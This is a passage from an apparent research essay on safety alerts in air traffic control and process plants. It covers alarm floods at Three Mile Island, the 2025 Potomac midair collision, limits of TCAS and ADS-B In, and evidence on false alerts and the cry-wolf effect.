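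Much of the benefit may therefore have come from choosing the right problems to mention, and less from shorter wording. Das and colleagues changed the choice of problems, the timing and the wording all at once, and they acknowledge that their results can't separate the effects of these changes. A third group that heard full-length alerts about only the problems missing from the briefing would have helped.

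The participants were also not operators. They were recruited online for a 40-minute task presented as a game, and nothing bad happened if they missed a failing battery. The program had an advantage over any real system because the experimenters wrote the briefing and so knew what each person had been told. In a control room, the system would have to infer what the operator had noticed and remembered, and a wrong inference could lead it to leave out information the operator needed.

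After each scene, participants marked which numbers they thought had been critical. Those who had heard the fitted alerts were no more accurate overall, although they had caught more problems at the time. One participant reported forgetting each problem as the next came up. Remembering the problems hardly matters when an alert needs one quick action, but it matters more when a controller has to hand traffic over to a colleague ten minutes later, or an engineer has to work out why several things have failed.

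### A hundred alarms at once

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the command to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Believing that the reactor system held too much water, they cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted.

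The operators almost certainly noticed that something was wrong, but they had no explanation for it, and each new alarm was another thing to explain. Fewer alarms would have helped, and so would a light that showed the valve's actual position.

The process industries now have standards for how many alarms one person should receive. ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, describes an alarm flood as a rate higher than the operator can manage, for example more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. Its benchmark for normal running is about one alarm per operator every 10 minutes, and it puts the most a person can handle over a long period at about two. A high-priority label is of little use to an operator if half of all alarms have it, and the standard suggests making roughly 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

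An average alarm rate can hide an alarm flood. One alarm every 10 minutes comes to 144 a day. A hypothetical plant with 100 alarms during a single 10-minute upset and 44 over the rest of the day would meet that average exactly, but its operator would be overwhelmed at the only time when the alarms matter. The standard therefore also limits how often floods may occur.

Engineers reduce the number of alarms by reviewing each one and deciding whether it is needed and how urgent it is, a process they call rationalisation. They can also program the system to suppress alarms that follow from a fault it has already signalled. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest using a single sound for each hazard, with one display listing all the alarms related to that hazard.

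Patterson saw a risk in suppressing alarms, because the right order of priority is sometimes hard to determine and a suppressed warning may be the clue that the crew need to make sense of the others. His alerts were silent most of the time, so he proposed playing two emergency sounds in each other's gaps to let the crew hear both. That works for two or perhaps three alarms, but not for 100. Engineers who rank alarms in advance also have to foresee which faults will occur together, and the crew of Qantas Flight 32 faced a combination that nobody had foreseen.

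### What to measure at work

Nearly all of these findings come from simulators, still pictures or ratings. Accident reports cover real operators, but they usually can't show whether someone who didn't respond failed to hear the alert or heard it and dismissed it.

Control rooms already record much of what researchers would need to study whether operators notice and understand alerts, but plants rarely analyse these logs. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant with different amounts of support, up to an AI-based aid. In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling fault caused an alarm flood, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating or shutting down. The simulator kept similar logs of how soon they acted, which displays they opened and which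 alarms they acknowledged or silenced. Amazu and colleagues found that some of these measures helped to predict whether a person would deal with the alarm correctly.

A field trial could introduce a new signal at some control centres before others and use such logs to compare them. For each alert, researchers would need to know when the signal began, what the operator was doing, and which action first dealt with the hazard. Controllers often act before the alert sounds, so researchers would have to count those cases separately, or an instruction the controller had already begun would look like an instant response. Eye tracking, or a short question soon afterwards, could help distinguish alerts that operators missed from those they judged unnecessary.

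Researchers should first measure how often trained operators miss an audible alert during ordinary work. If they miss only 1 or 2%, better sounds can prevent few accidents, and designers would do more good by giving earlier warnings or reducing false alerts. If the rate is close to the students' 29%, even an accurate, perfectly timed alert will often go unheard, and the case for alerting a second sense or intervening automatically becomes much stronger.

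## Is there time for a person to respond?

In a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events. Homendy cited that range as head of the NTSB in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her analysis for Congress of the collision that killed 67 people near Washington on 29 January 2025. A conflict alert gave the controller 26 seconds' notice of the collision. Even at the shortest average in the study, detecting the problem would have taken more than half of that time.

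Pilots who rely on their eyes also have little time to respond. The FAA estimates that it takes about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise a collision course, decide what to do and move the controls, and for the aircraft to respond. Models based on test flights suggest that a sizeable minority of pilots would see the other aircraft too late. With two aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight, an unwarned pilot would have an 85% chance of having seen the other aircraft by 12 seconds before impact.

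In field trials by John Andrews, a traffic alert made pilots' searches for other aircraft about eight times as effective. A command to maneuver saves more time because the pilot doesn't have to find the other aircraft first. Near Washington, the controller and the airliner's crew both received alerts, but neither crew received a command that could have separated the aircraft.

### The last two minutes

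The airliner was a CRJ700 regional jet, PSA Airlines Flight 5342, arriving from the south to land on runway 1. The controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead, which would leave room for departures. Meanwhile an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on a published route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters on separate radio frequencies, so each crew could hear the controller but not the other crew.

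About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a CRJ was circling to runway 33. Poor reception kept the crew from hearing the word "circling". The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied almost immediately that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot who can see the other aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it. The controller agreed. The instructor had probably picked out the wrong lights. He had good reason to expect the jet to fly straight towards runway 1, because only 5–7% of arrivals from the south had landed on runway 33 in the previous year.

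NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reconstructs what followed.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The controller's conflict alert begins |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they have the CRJ in sight |
| 19 | The jet's crew receive a traffic advisory |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the CRJ, but one of its pilots presses a microphone switch and blocks most of the message |
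| 15 | The instructor reports an aircraft in sight and asks again for visual separation, and the controller approves |
| 6 | The instructor asks the other pilot to move left, towards the jet's approach path |
| 1 | The jet's crew pull back hard on the controls |

The controller spoke about 6 seconds after the alert began, which was quick given that he had 12 aircraft on frequency and was finishing a call with another helicopter. The alert may not have prompted him to speak, because he remembered noticing the conflict during his own scan. It also didn't indicate how serious the conflict was. The system uses the same signal for all three of its conflict detection methods, and controllers at this tower heard it often, including for aircraft that were already moving apart.

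The larger problem was that the controller asked the helicopter crew a question instead of giving the safety alert that FAA rules call for when aircraft are dangerously close. That alert should give the other aircraft's position, offer an escape manoeuvre if there is one, and end with the word "immediately". He also never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter. Homendy explains that asking a question takes less mental effort than working out a position, a distance and an instruction, and that a busy controller has little capacity to spare.

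A proper safety alert might still have worked. If the controller had started one 20 seconds before impact and taken 5 seconds to say it, the crew would have had 15 seconds left, 2.5 more than the FAA's 12.5. If told explicitly to turn or climb, they would not have needed to find the other aircraft first. The NTSB analysis concludes that a standard safety alert to either crew could have let them avoid the collision. But one blocked transmission could have used up the extra 2.5 seconds.

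### An advisory the crew could not act on

The jet's crew received their traffic advisory at about 450 feet above the ground, when the helicopter was just over a nautical mile away. PSA had trained them to look for the traffic but not to manoeuvre on the advisory alone.

The pilots were already busy. The captain was turning by hand onto the final approach while controlling the jet's speed and descent. The first officer had to check that the approach was stable and watch an airplane taking off from runway 1, which did not clear their path until 4 seconds after the advisory. If he had looked at the traffic display, he would have seen a symbol showing an aircraft a mile ahead and 200 feet below. If he had looked outside, dense city lights would have hidden the helicopter for the next 9 seconds. The helicopter was then easier to see for about 10 seconds, which is less time than the FAA estimates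 a pilot needs to see and avoid another aircraft.

The voice alert was just "Traffic, traffic", with no direction. The display may not have shown one either. TCAS II sometimes cannot determine a bearing, and the flight recorder does not log whether it did.

TCAS II does not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent, so this crew could not have received one. Investigators asked five PSA pilots about the limit, and only one knew the right altitude. A pilot who does not know about the limit could reasonably take the lack of a command to mean that the other aircraft is not a serious threat. This crew may also have heard the controller tell the helicopter to pass behind them, which would have reassured them.

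The ban on manoeuvring makes sense at higher altitudes, where the traffic advisory prepares the crew for a command. Below 900 feet no command will follow, so a crew who can't see the other aircraft get an alert but aren't allowed to manoeuvre in response.

In theory, the helicopter crew had their own informing alert. They carried tablets with a navigation app that could display nearby traffic, and the NTSB calculated that it could have alerted them 48 seconds before impact. Army pilots usually strapped the tablets to their thighs, but said they did not look at them on these low routes because flying took too much attention. Their helmets could not receive sound from the tablets, and the helicopter was too noisy for them to hear it otherwise. The app also gives no spoken alerts below 250 feet, and the helicopter was only 9 feet above that.

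### What better alerts might have done

The NTSB simulated an alerting system based on ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position because someone had set up its transponder incorrectly. That would not have mattered much, because ground stations also send out radar positions for aircraft that do not broadcast. The jet's crew would have heard two spoken alerts:

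- 59 seconds before impact, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending"
- 35 seconds before impact, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles"

These alerts would have come 40 and 16 seconds before the one the crew received, and would have told them where to look. The simulation calculated only when the alerts would have sounded. It did not test whether pilots on a circling approach would have found the helicopter, which would still have had the city lights behind it. The main benefit may have been time to ask the controller about the traffic or to abandon the approach while the aircraft were still well apart.

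MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated collision avoidance systems that give commands. It ran each set-up at least 100 times with different errors in the surveillance data, and counted how often the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories but always followed resolution advisories, responding 5 seconds after the first and 3 seconds after any later one.

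| Equipment | Reduction in near-collision risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, with commands allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with commands allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| Draft version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter, existing TCAS II limits on the jet | More than 50% |

With its current altitude limits, which are the same as those of TCAS II, ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew a traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but still no command. ACAS Xr did less well partly because the draft stops alerting below 200 feet, and the helicopter was not much higher than that. The laboratory expected a much greater benefit if that limit were lowered to 100 feet.

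A rough calculation helps to explain why commands did so well. The jet was descending at about 9 feet per second. Suppose its crew had pulled up into a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, with the 5-second delay and the acceleration that TCAS II assumes. Five seconds into the manoeuvre, the jet would have been about 100 feet above its original path, and it would have gained another 34 feet with each further second. A command 15 seconds before impact would therefore have gained about 270 feet. A crew who took 10 seconds to respond would have gained only 100. (This ignores the time that engines take to build up thrust, which matters for a jet flying slowly with its wheels down.)

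The assumption that every pilot complies is optimistic. In EUROCONTROL's radar study, crews were following only a little over half of resolution advisories correctly after 8 seconds. If 55% of crews followed the command and the rest did nothing, the 90% reduction would shrink to about 50%. Crews might do better on approach, because a climb command resembles the go-around they practise regularly, or worse, because they are busier.

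Automatic intervention would not have been simple to add either. The captain had disconnected the autopilot two and a half minutes before the collision to fly the circling approach. Airbus's system flies resolution advisories through the autopilot, but if the crew are already flying by hand, it only shows them guidance.

### Seventy-five feet

The NTSB listed the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft only as a contributing factor in the collision. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and its failure to review the route or act on warnings about it. The NTSB also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear by sight, the overloaded tower team, and the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter errors.

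The route chart limited helicopters on this stretch to 200 feet. A helicopter flying at that height over the eastern shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. The gap was smaller further from the shore. Permitted altimeter errors could add up to more than 100 feet, and the helicopter crew probably saw a reading about 100 feet too low. The crew was flying too high, which was common on this route. Of 523 helicopter flights on its northern part over 13 months, 49% exceeded the altitude limits at some point.

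Controllers used visual separation to avoid delays. Without it, they had to keep airplanes and helicopters 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically, which would often have meant holding helicopters or sending airliners around for another approach. Visual separation has no minimum distance. Helicopter pilots habitually requested it as soon as a controller mentioned traffic, and one Army instructor admitted he sometimes did so before seeing the other aircraft.

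The chart also creates a problem for anyone who wants lower limits on commands. A system that treats 100 feet as a near-collision could not have distinguished a helicopter following this route correctly from one about to hit a jet, at least until very late. The FAA removed this part of the route in March 2025. That did more for safety there than an alert could, because jets and helicopters no longer depend on anyone responding within 20 seconds.

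One controller was assigned two jobs, although enough staff were on duty to handle the helicopters separately. The NTSB analysis concludes that handling them separately might have produced an earlier and more useful warning. Splitting the work could have given people more time to respond without any change to the alerting software.

### The argument over ADS-B In

Since January 2020, the FAA has required aircraft in most controlled US airspace to broadcast their position (ADS-B Out), but not to be able to receive other aircraft's broadcasts (ADS-B In). The NTSB wants the FAA to require ADS-B In, with audible alerts for pilots, wherever it already requires ADS-B Out. It wants the same for military aircraft. It argues that pilots cannot reliably see other aircraft in time, and that most aircraft already transmit information that would help.

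For years the FAA preferred to encourage ADS-B In rather than require it. In November 2024, two months before the collision, it told the NTSB that existing requirements were adequate. At the investigation's hearing, a senior FAA official said the agency now supported ADS-B In for newly built aircraft and for aircraft in airspace where ADS-B Out is required.

The practical objections are reasonable. No manufacturer had a certified ADS-B In product for the CRJ700 at the time of the accident, so PSA could not have bought one. The spoken alerts in the simulation follow a standard intended for small private aircraft, and airline crews in busy airspace might hear them often. The alerts also depend entirely on ADS-B data, whereas ACAS X checks those data against transponder replies. In its guidance, the FAA tells pilots not to leave their assigned path based on the display.

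American Airlines, which has ADS-B In on more than 300 of its Airbus A321s, reports that arrivals became more efficient in two trials with the FAA, and one of its captains testified that the display makes pilots more aware of nearby traffic. This evidence from service is useful, but it does not establish how much ADS-B In reduces collisions. The best argument for ADS-B In is that the jet's crew could have used information with 59 seconds left, instead of needing a command with 19.

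Security exemptions allow some military aircraft not to broadcast over ADS-B, which makes ADS-B In less useful to aircraft near them, especially outside radar coverage. The NTSB analysis found that the helicopter's missing broadcast did not contribute to this collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no ADS-B In.

Congress has spent much of 2026 on two bills, the ALERT Act and the ROTOR Act. In February, the NTSB (2026) told House committees that it could not support their ALERT Act as introduced, partly because the bill did not require ADS-B In for all aircraft in airspace where ADS-B Out is compulsory. The ROTOR Act, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, became the vehicle for a compromise. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that by 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had agreed on ADS-B In but not on military aircraft.

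Four House and Senate committees reached a final agreement on 7 December, ending the remaining dispute (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The new ROTOR Act merges two bills (Werner, *Congress Finally Reaches Deal For Updated Flight Safety Regulations*, 2026). It would require ADS-B In by 2031 and includes military aviation reforms and reviews of helicopter routes (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (Scripps News, 2026) describes it as covering all military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace. The agreement still needs a vote, so the mandate is not yet law.

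### How low can commands go?

ADS-B In would give crews information earlier, but it would not give them a command if they failed to use that information. Regulators would have to lower the altitude limits on resolution advisories for crews to receive such a command.

The limits exist partly because of older technology. Aircraft waiting on the ground used to set off resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so software can now filter out many of these advisories, but the limits have not changed. The NTSB recommends that the FAA evaluate lower limits for ACAS Xa and, if they prove safe, require them on both new and existing airliners.

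Lower limits could cause other problems. Close to the ground, the system can command a crew to climb or stop descending, but it cannot safely command them to descend, which limits its options if the other aircraft is above. A crew who climb away from a landing may also meet an aircraft that has just taken off. Unneeded commands could be common at an airport like Washington's. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters in the area came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. The Lincoln Laboratory simulations covered one encounter that ended in a collision, so they cannot show how many of these ordinary passes would have set off a command.

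Researchers could find out by running ACAS Xa on recorded flights at many airports, with limits of 900, 600, 400 and 300 feet, and counting the commands at each. They would then need to put airline crews in simulators on demanding approaches, including circling ones at night, and measure how quickly and correctly they respond. A lower limit is worth having if

collision risk removed per approach > unneeded commands per approach × chance that an unneeded command causes a crash

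As an invented example, suppose a lower limit prevents one collision in every 100 million approaches and produces one unneeded command in every 10,000. The limit improves safety only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the unneeded commands leads to a crash. If better software reduced unneeded commands to one in every 100,000 approaches, the limit would improve safety as long as fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them led to a crash.

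A simulator trial with a few dozen crews could not measure such small risks directly, but it could measure how much response times vary and what share of crews climb too weakly or not at all. Researchers could then use those figures instead of assuming that the pilot always responds after 5 seconds. Airlines could also run the lower limits silently in flight, recording each command the system would have given and the positions of other aircraft at the time. If the commands were rare on normal approaches and would have left the crew a clear path, the FAA would have good grounds to lower the limits.

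## Do false alerts stop people responding?

In the half hour before the Washington collision, a conflict alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, according to Homendy. The number of separate alerts may have been higher or lower, because one alert can last through several transmissions and the recording leaves out any that sounded in between. If hardly any of these alerts call for action, controllers may learn to ignore them all, including the rare one that does. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

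Reports from air traffic control give reason to take this concern seriously. In 2006 the NTSB cited 11 accident investigations in which controllers had not noticed or not acted properly on a conflict or low-altitude alert. Another investigation found that someone had muted the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. According to the controllers' federation IFATCA, nuisance alerts have led some air traffic services to switch off safety systems completely.

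But these cases don't establish that false alerts were the cause, since a busy controller may simply not have heard the alert.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two properties of a detector. Sensitivity is how well it distinguishes danger from safety, and threshold is how much evidence of danger it requires before it gives an alert. A correct alert is called a hit.

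Suppose the system reduces its evidence to a single score. Dangerous situations tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the sensitivity is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alert rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(99%) is 2.33 and z(1%) is −2.33. A system that catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alert in 1% of safe situations has a d′ of about 4.65.

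Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, so reducing missed alerts this way increases false ones, and vice versa. Better sensors, better predictions or more data can reduce both, because they increase d′.

Designers of air traffic alerts choose low thresholds because failing to warn of a collision is much worse than causing an unneeded glance at the screen. If failing to warn does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alert, it makes sense to alert whenever the chance of danger is above roughly 1 in 1,000.

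Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, add that the theory in this form ignores time. For example, two aircraft may be heading for the same point, with one due to turn away in 12 seconds. Software without information about the turn will give a false alert unless it waits. But if it always waits, some of its correct alerts will come too late to be useful.

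### When danger is rare

Even a very sensitive system can give mostly false alerts. Suppose danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 intervals, and the system has the 99% hit rate and 1% false-alert rate of the example above. In 100,000 intervals, 100 are dangerous and the system catches 99 of them. It also gives a false alert in 1% of the 99,900 safe intervals, which is 999 false alerts. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts are right, or about 9%. In general,

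share of alerts that are right = (p × hit rate) ÷ (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alert rate)

where p is the proportion of intervals that are dangerous. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alert rate has to fall to about 0.1%. A designer can get there by raising the threshold or by improving the sensitivity:

| Design | Hit rate | False-alert rate | Alerts that are right | Missed dangers per 100,000 intervals |
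|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (d′ = 4.65) | 99% | 1% | 9% | 1 |
| Higher threshold (d′ = 4.65) | 94% | 0.1% | 49% | 6 |
| Better sensitivity (d′ = 5.42) | 99% | 0.1% | 50% | 1 |

With a higher threshold, the system gives a tenth as many false alerts but misses six dangers instead of one. Which design is safer depends on how much false alerts discourage operators from responding to true ones, known as the cry-wolf effect. If the original design's extra false alerts make operators respond to about 5% fewer true alerts, it loses its advantage. If operators respond equally well to both designs, the original is safer.

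### Three ways to set off the same alert

Any of three algorithms can trigger the US conflict alert on its own. One checks for conflicts between aircraft on straight paths, another for conflicts during manoeuvres, and the third for aircraft that are close together. Some of this logic predicts where the aircraft are going, while some uses only their current positions.

The controller gets the same sound, flashing "CA" beside the aircraft and red entry in a list, whichever algorithm detects the conflict. An alert for two aircraft that might come close if neither turns can therefore look and sound the same as one for two aircraft that are already dangerously close. The controller has to work out the difference from positions, altitudes and flight paths, so it takes longer to understand the alert.

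Traffic near airports is especially hard to predict because it is dense, flight plans are imprecise, and aircraft often make large turns and routinely fly close to the minimum separation (Verma, 2013). The software also can't detect that a pilot has agreed to keep clear of another aircraft by sight. Controllers at Washington reported alerts that continued after they had dealt with the problem.

The NTSB's estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts are nuisances comes from Allendoerfer and colleagues, who matched 607 alerts at 5 en route centres and 17 terminal facilities with recordings of what controllers said. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts en route and 44% in terminal areas. When they did respond, they had acted before the alert for 67% of the aircraft. Adding these two groups gives the estimate. In terminal areas, for example, 44% plus 67% of the remaining 56% is about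 81%.

This is a broad definition of a nuisance. An alert that agrees with what a controller has just done gives no new information, but it has correctly detected a conflict, and a backup will often duplicate the work of a competent person. The same researchers, in Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, gave the lower figures of 62% and 44%. The figure depends heavily on what researchers count:

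| Study | Alerts | Counted as false or nuisance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | 497 en route | No loss of separation was coming | 47% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | 607 en route and terminal | Controllers did not respond | 62% en route, 44% terminal |
| Allendoerfer and colleagues | The same 607 | Controllers did not respond, or had already acted | 87% en route, 81% terminal |

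These percentages don't measure how often alerts interrupt controllers. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes a system in West African upper airspace that recorded 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, or about one a day. Washington's controllers heard alerts far more often, so the same percentage of nuisance alerts would distract them much more.

None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the FAA team's wider sample ended in an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. Many involved military, training or helicopter flights whose movements controllers had arranged beforehand. Controllers who did not respond to such alerts were using good judgement, so researchers looking for a cry-wolf effect have to examine how people respond to true alerts.

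### Compliance and reliance in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the effect in *Cry-wolf* (1983). In his experiments, experimenters threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. The volunteers were less afraid the second time. This is good evidence that a false alarm weakens the emotional response to the next alarm. It is weaker evidence that false alarms stop operators responding, because operators can stop being frightened by an alert and still check it.

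Later researchers measured what people did, and separated compliance, the tendency to respond when the system gives an alert, from reliance, the tendency to assume that all is well while it is silent. In theory, false alerts reduce compliance and missed alerts reduce reliance. An operator who knows a system misses things has to keep checking the instruments, which takes attention away from other work.

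Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested this in two experiments with a simulated drone. Pilots flew between waypoints and searched for targets while an automatic aid monitored four gauges. As predicted, more missed alerts affected only reliance, which is how far pilots trusted the aid when it was silent. More false alerts seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, which is how readily pilots responded to an alert. The statistical evidence for this was weak, partly because the pilots experienced only two or three errors of the more common kind.

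Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, therefore exposed people to far more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a safe range. These failures happened in 40 of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. A quarter of the students had no aid, and a quarter had one that was always right. Another quarter had an aid that caught every failure but also gave 32 false alerts, and the rest had one that gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance what kind of errors to expect.

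| Aid | Pressed the key after a true alert | Pressed the key after a false alert | Student's own d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 3.03 |
| Always right | 96% | n/a | 3.20 |
| 32 false alerts | 93% | 35% | 2.04 |
| 32 missed failures | 100% | n/a | 2.61 |

False alerts harmed detection the most, and students who received them did significantly worse than students with no aid. These students still responded to 93% of true alerts, only slightly fewer than students whose aid was always right, even though 44% of the alerts they received were false. Their detection suffered mostly because they believed about a third of the false alerts.

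False alerts also affected the students' joystick task. Before any alert or failure in a trial, students whose aid gave false alerts had an average tracking error of 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and 131 or less for the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be chance. The aid that gave false alerts had never missed a failure, so students could safely ignore the gauge while the aid was silent, but they seem to have kept checking it anyway. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues), an earlier drone experiment that tracked pilots' eyes, fits this explanation. According to Dixon and colleagues, false alerts in that experiment drew pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

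So false alerts can do more harm than wasting the time a person spends answering them. The experiment is weaker evidence of how trained operators respond to rare dangers, because each group had only eight students and a failure occurred in half of the trials.

### How reliable does an aid have to be?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined studies that compared working with an imperfect aid to working without one. People in these studies could see all the information the aid was using. Wickens and Dixon estimated that people do better without an aid if it is less than about 70% reliable.

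Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the FAA, using 12 studies. They estimated 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The two estimates are close, but the interval is so wide that an aid that is right half the time could be either useful or harmful.

A more basic problem is that these studies define reliability as the share of all the system's decisions that are correct, including decisions not to alert. By this measure, the system in the rare-event example is 99% reliable even though 91% of its alerts are false. Allendoerfer and colleagues compared the 70% figure with their nuisance rate of over 80% and concluded that conflict alerts would have to improve dramatically before they could be said to help controllers significantly. That comparison confuses two different measures, because a system can easily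 be more than 70% reliable while most of its alerts are wrong.

Rein and colleagues also found no statistically reliable relationship between performance and the share of alerts that were right. They then tried to judge Conflict Probe, a planning tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval when they gave it credit for staying silent about a large number of safe pairs of aircraft, and below the whole interval when they gave it no credit for silence. There are always many pairs of aircraft that no one would expect to collide, so an analyst can get almost any reliability figure by choosing how many to include. The 70% rule may be useful for laboratory aids tested with danger present half the time, but it can't show whether a conflict alert is worth having.

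### Controllers who kept responding

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues investigated whether the high false-alert rate of real conflict alerts was making controllers ignore true ones or respond to them late. Their conference paper on the research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), describes radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. The researchers classified each alert as true or false and looked for a change in an aircraft's path as evidence that the controller had responded.

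Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, and the rate varied between facilities. Facilities with higher rates did not have more missing or late responses, which suggests that false alerts did not teach controllers to ignore true ones. These facilities did not have more losses of separation either. Controllers often responded before the alert.

This is the best evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect among controllers, and it partly agrees with the laboratory results. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had almost the same proportion of false alerts, 44%, and also kept responding to the true ones. However, they detected problems less accurately and did worse on their other task. Radar tracks can't measure whether false alerts distract controllers.

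Controllers also depend less on the alert than the students did. The students had to read a difficult gauge while doing something else, whereas watching traffic is the controller's main job. Controllers who have already seen the conflict will turn the aircraft even if they don't trust the alert. The en route system also signals conflicts with a silent blink, so its false alerts are probably easier to tolerate than those in a tower.

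The field study could still have missed a moderate effect. About 263 of its alerts were true. If controllers had already acted in two-thirds of those cases, as they had in the FAA team's sample, only about 90 true alerts across five facilities were left to test whether controllers responded to the alert itself. Differences in traffic or training between the facilities may also have hidden the effect. A change of path is also an incomplete measure of response. In the FAA team's sample, which included terminal areas, controllers gave an advisory or alert to 91% of the aircraft they responded to but a control instruction to only 27%.

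The evidence from Washington is similarly mixed. The controller spoke within about 6 seconds of the alert, so he did not ignore the danger, even after half an hour of frequent alerts. But he remembered noticing the conflict himself, and his response was weaker than the situation required. Frequent nuisance alerts might have made the situation seem more routine, but the investigation cannot confirm that.

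### Fewer alerts

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold for alerts. EUROCONTROL's *Model-based performance evaluation of STCA operations* (2010) compared two types of conflict alert, one designed mainly to prevent collisions and the other also to protect the standard separation between aircraft. The collision-focused designs gave far fewer alerts in less severe encounters and about as many in the most severe ones. This suggests that some systems could drop many alerts with little loss of safety, although the result comes from a model, and the study didn't measure whether controllers respond better to the alerts that remain.

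Another way to raise the threshold is to have the system look less far ahead. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation with controllers to test a shorter look-ahead time for terminal alerts. A preliminary field study in 2018 had suggested that 30 or 35 seconds instead of 40 might reduce nuisance alerts without compromising safety. The FAA planned to publish the results of the simulation in 2024. The lost warning time could matter, because a 10-second delay is most of the time a controller needs to give an instruction by radio.

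Some experimental evidence also supports low thresholds. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer with a joystick while watching a traffic display for conflicts. In one experiment, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alerts in 80 encounters. In another, with a lower threshold and different pilots, it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alerts.

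With the lower threshold, pilots responded about a second later when the steering was easy, which is a small cry-wolf effect. But they were much better at telling conflicts from safe encounters, with a d′ of 3.38 instead of 1.89, and their steering error was 11% smaller. The alerts were only slightly more sensitive, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why the pilots improved so much. They also warned against applying the result to systems with much lower thresholds, because about 70% of the alerts in their experiment were correct. In a doctoral dissertation on the same kind of display, Colcombe reported four experiments in which aids with more false alarms made people worse at their other task.

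Making a system better at distinguishing real conflicts from harmless ones avoids the trade between false alerts and missed ones. In simulations, Tang (2014) tested a terminal alerting system that used limited data on aircraft's intended paths. At its normal setting, the system more than halved the alerts involving aircraft not under the controller's control, compared with the existing conflict alert. A stricter setting eliminated nuisance alerts for aircraft on visual approaches. The method depends on knowing the intended path, which changed near Washington when the jet's crew accepted a different runway at short notice.

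Some nuisance alerts result from poor settings, and removing them should not reduce safety. Allendoerfer and colleagues recorded a controller explaining to a pilot that low-altitude warnings kept going off on a correctly flown approach because someone had entered the wrong altitudes in the system. For other alerts that keep recurring, they propose something like a snooze button. A controller could silence an alert when the aircraft are 75 seconds from losing separation, and it would return if the time fell to 45 seconds. This would stop the repetition while still giving the controller a second chance to catch a mistake.

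### Alerts that show how serious the danger is

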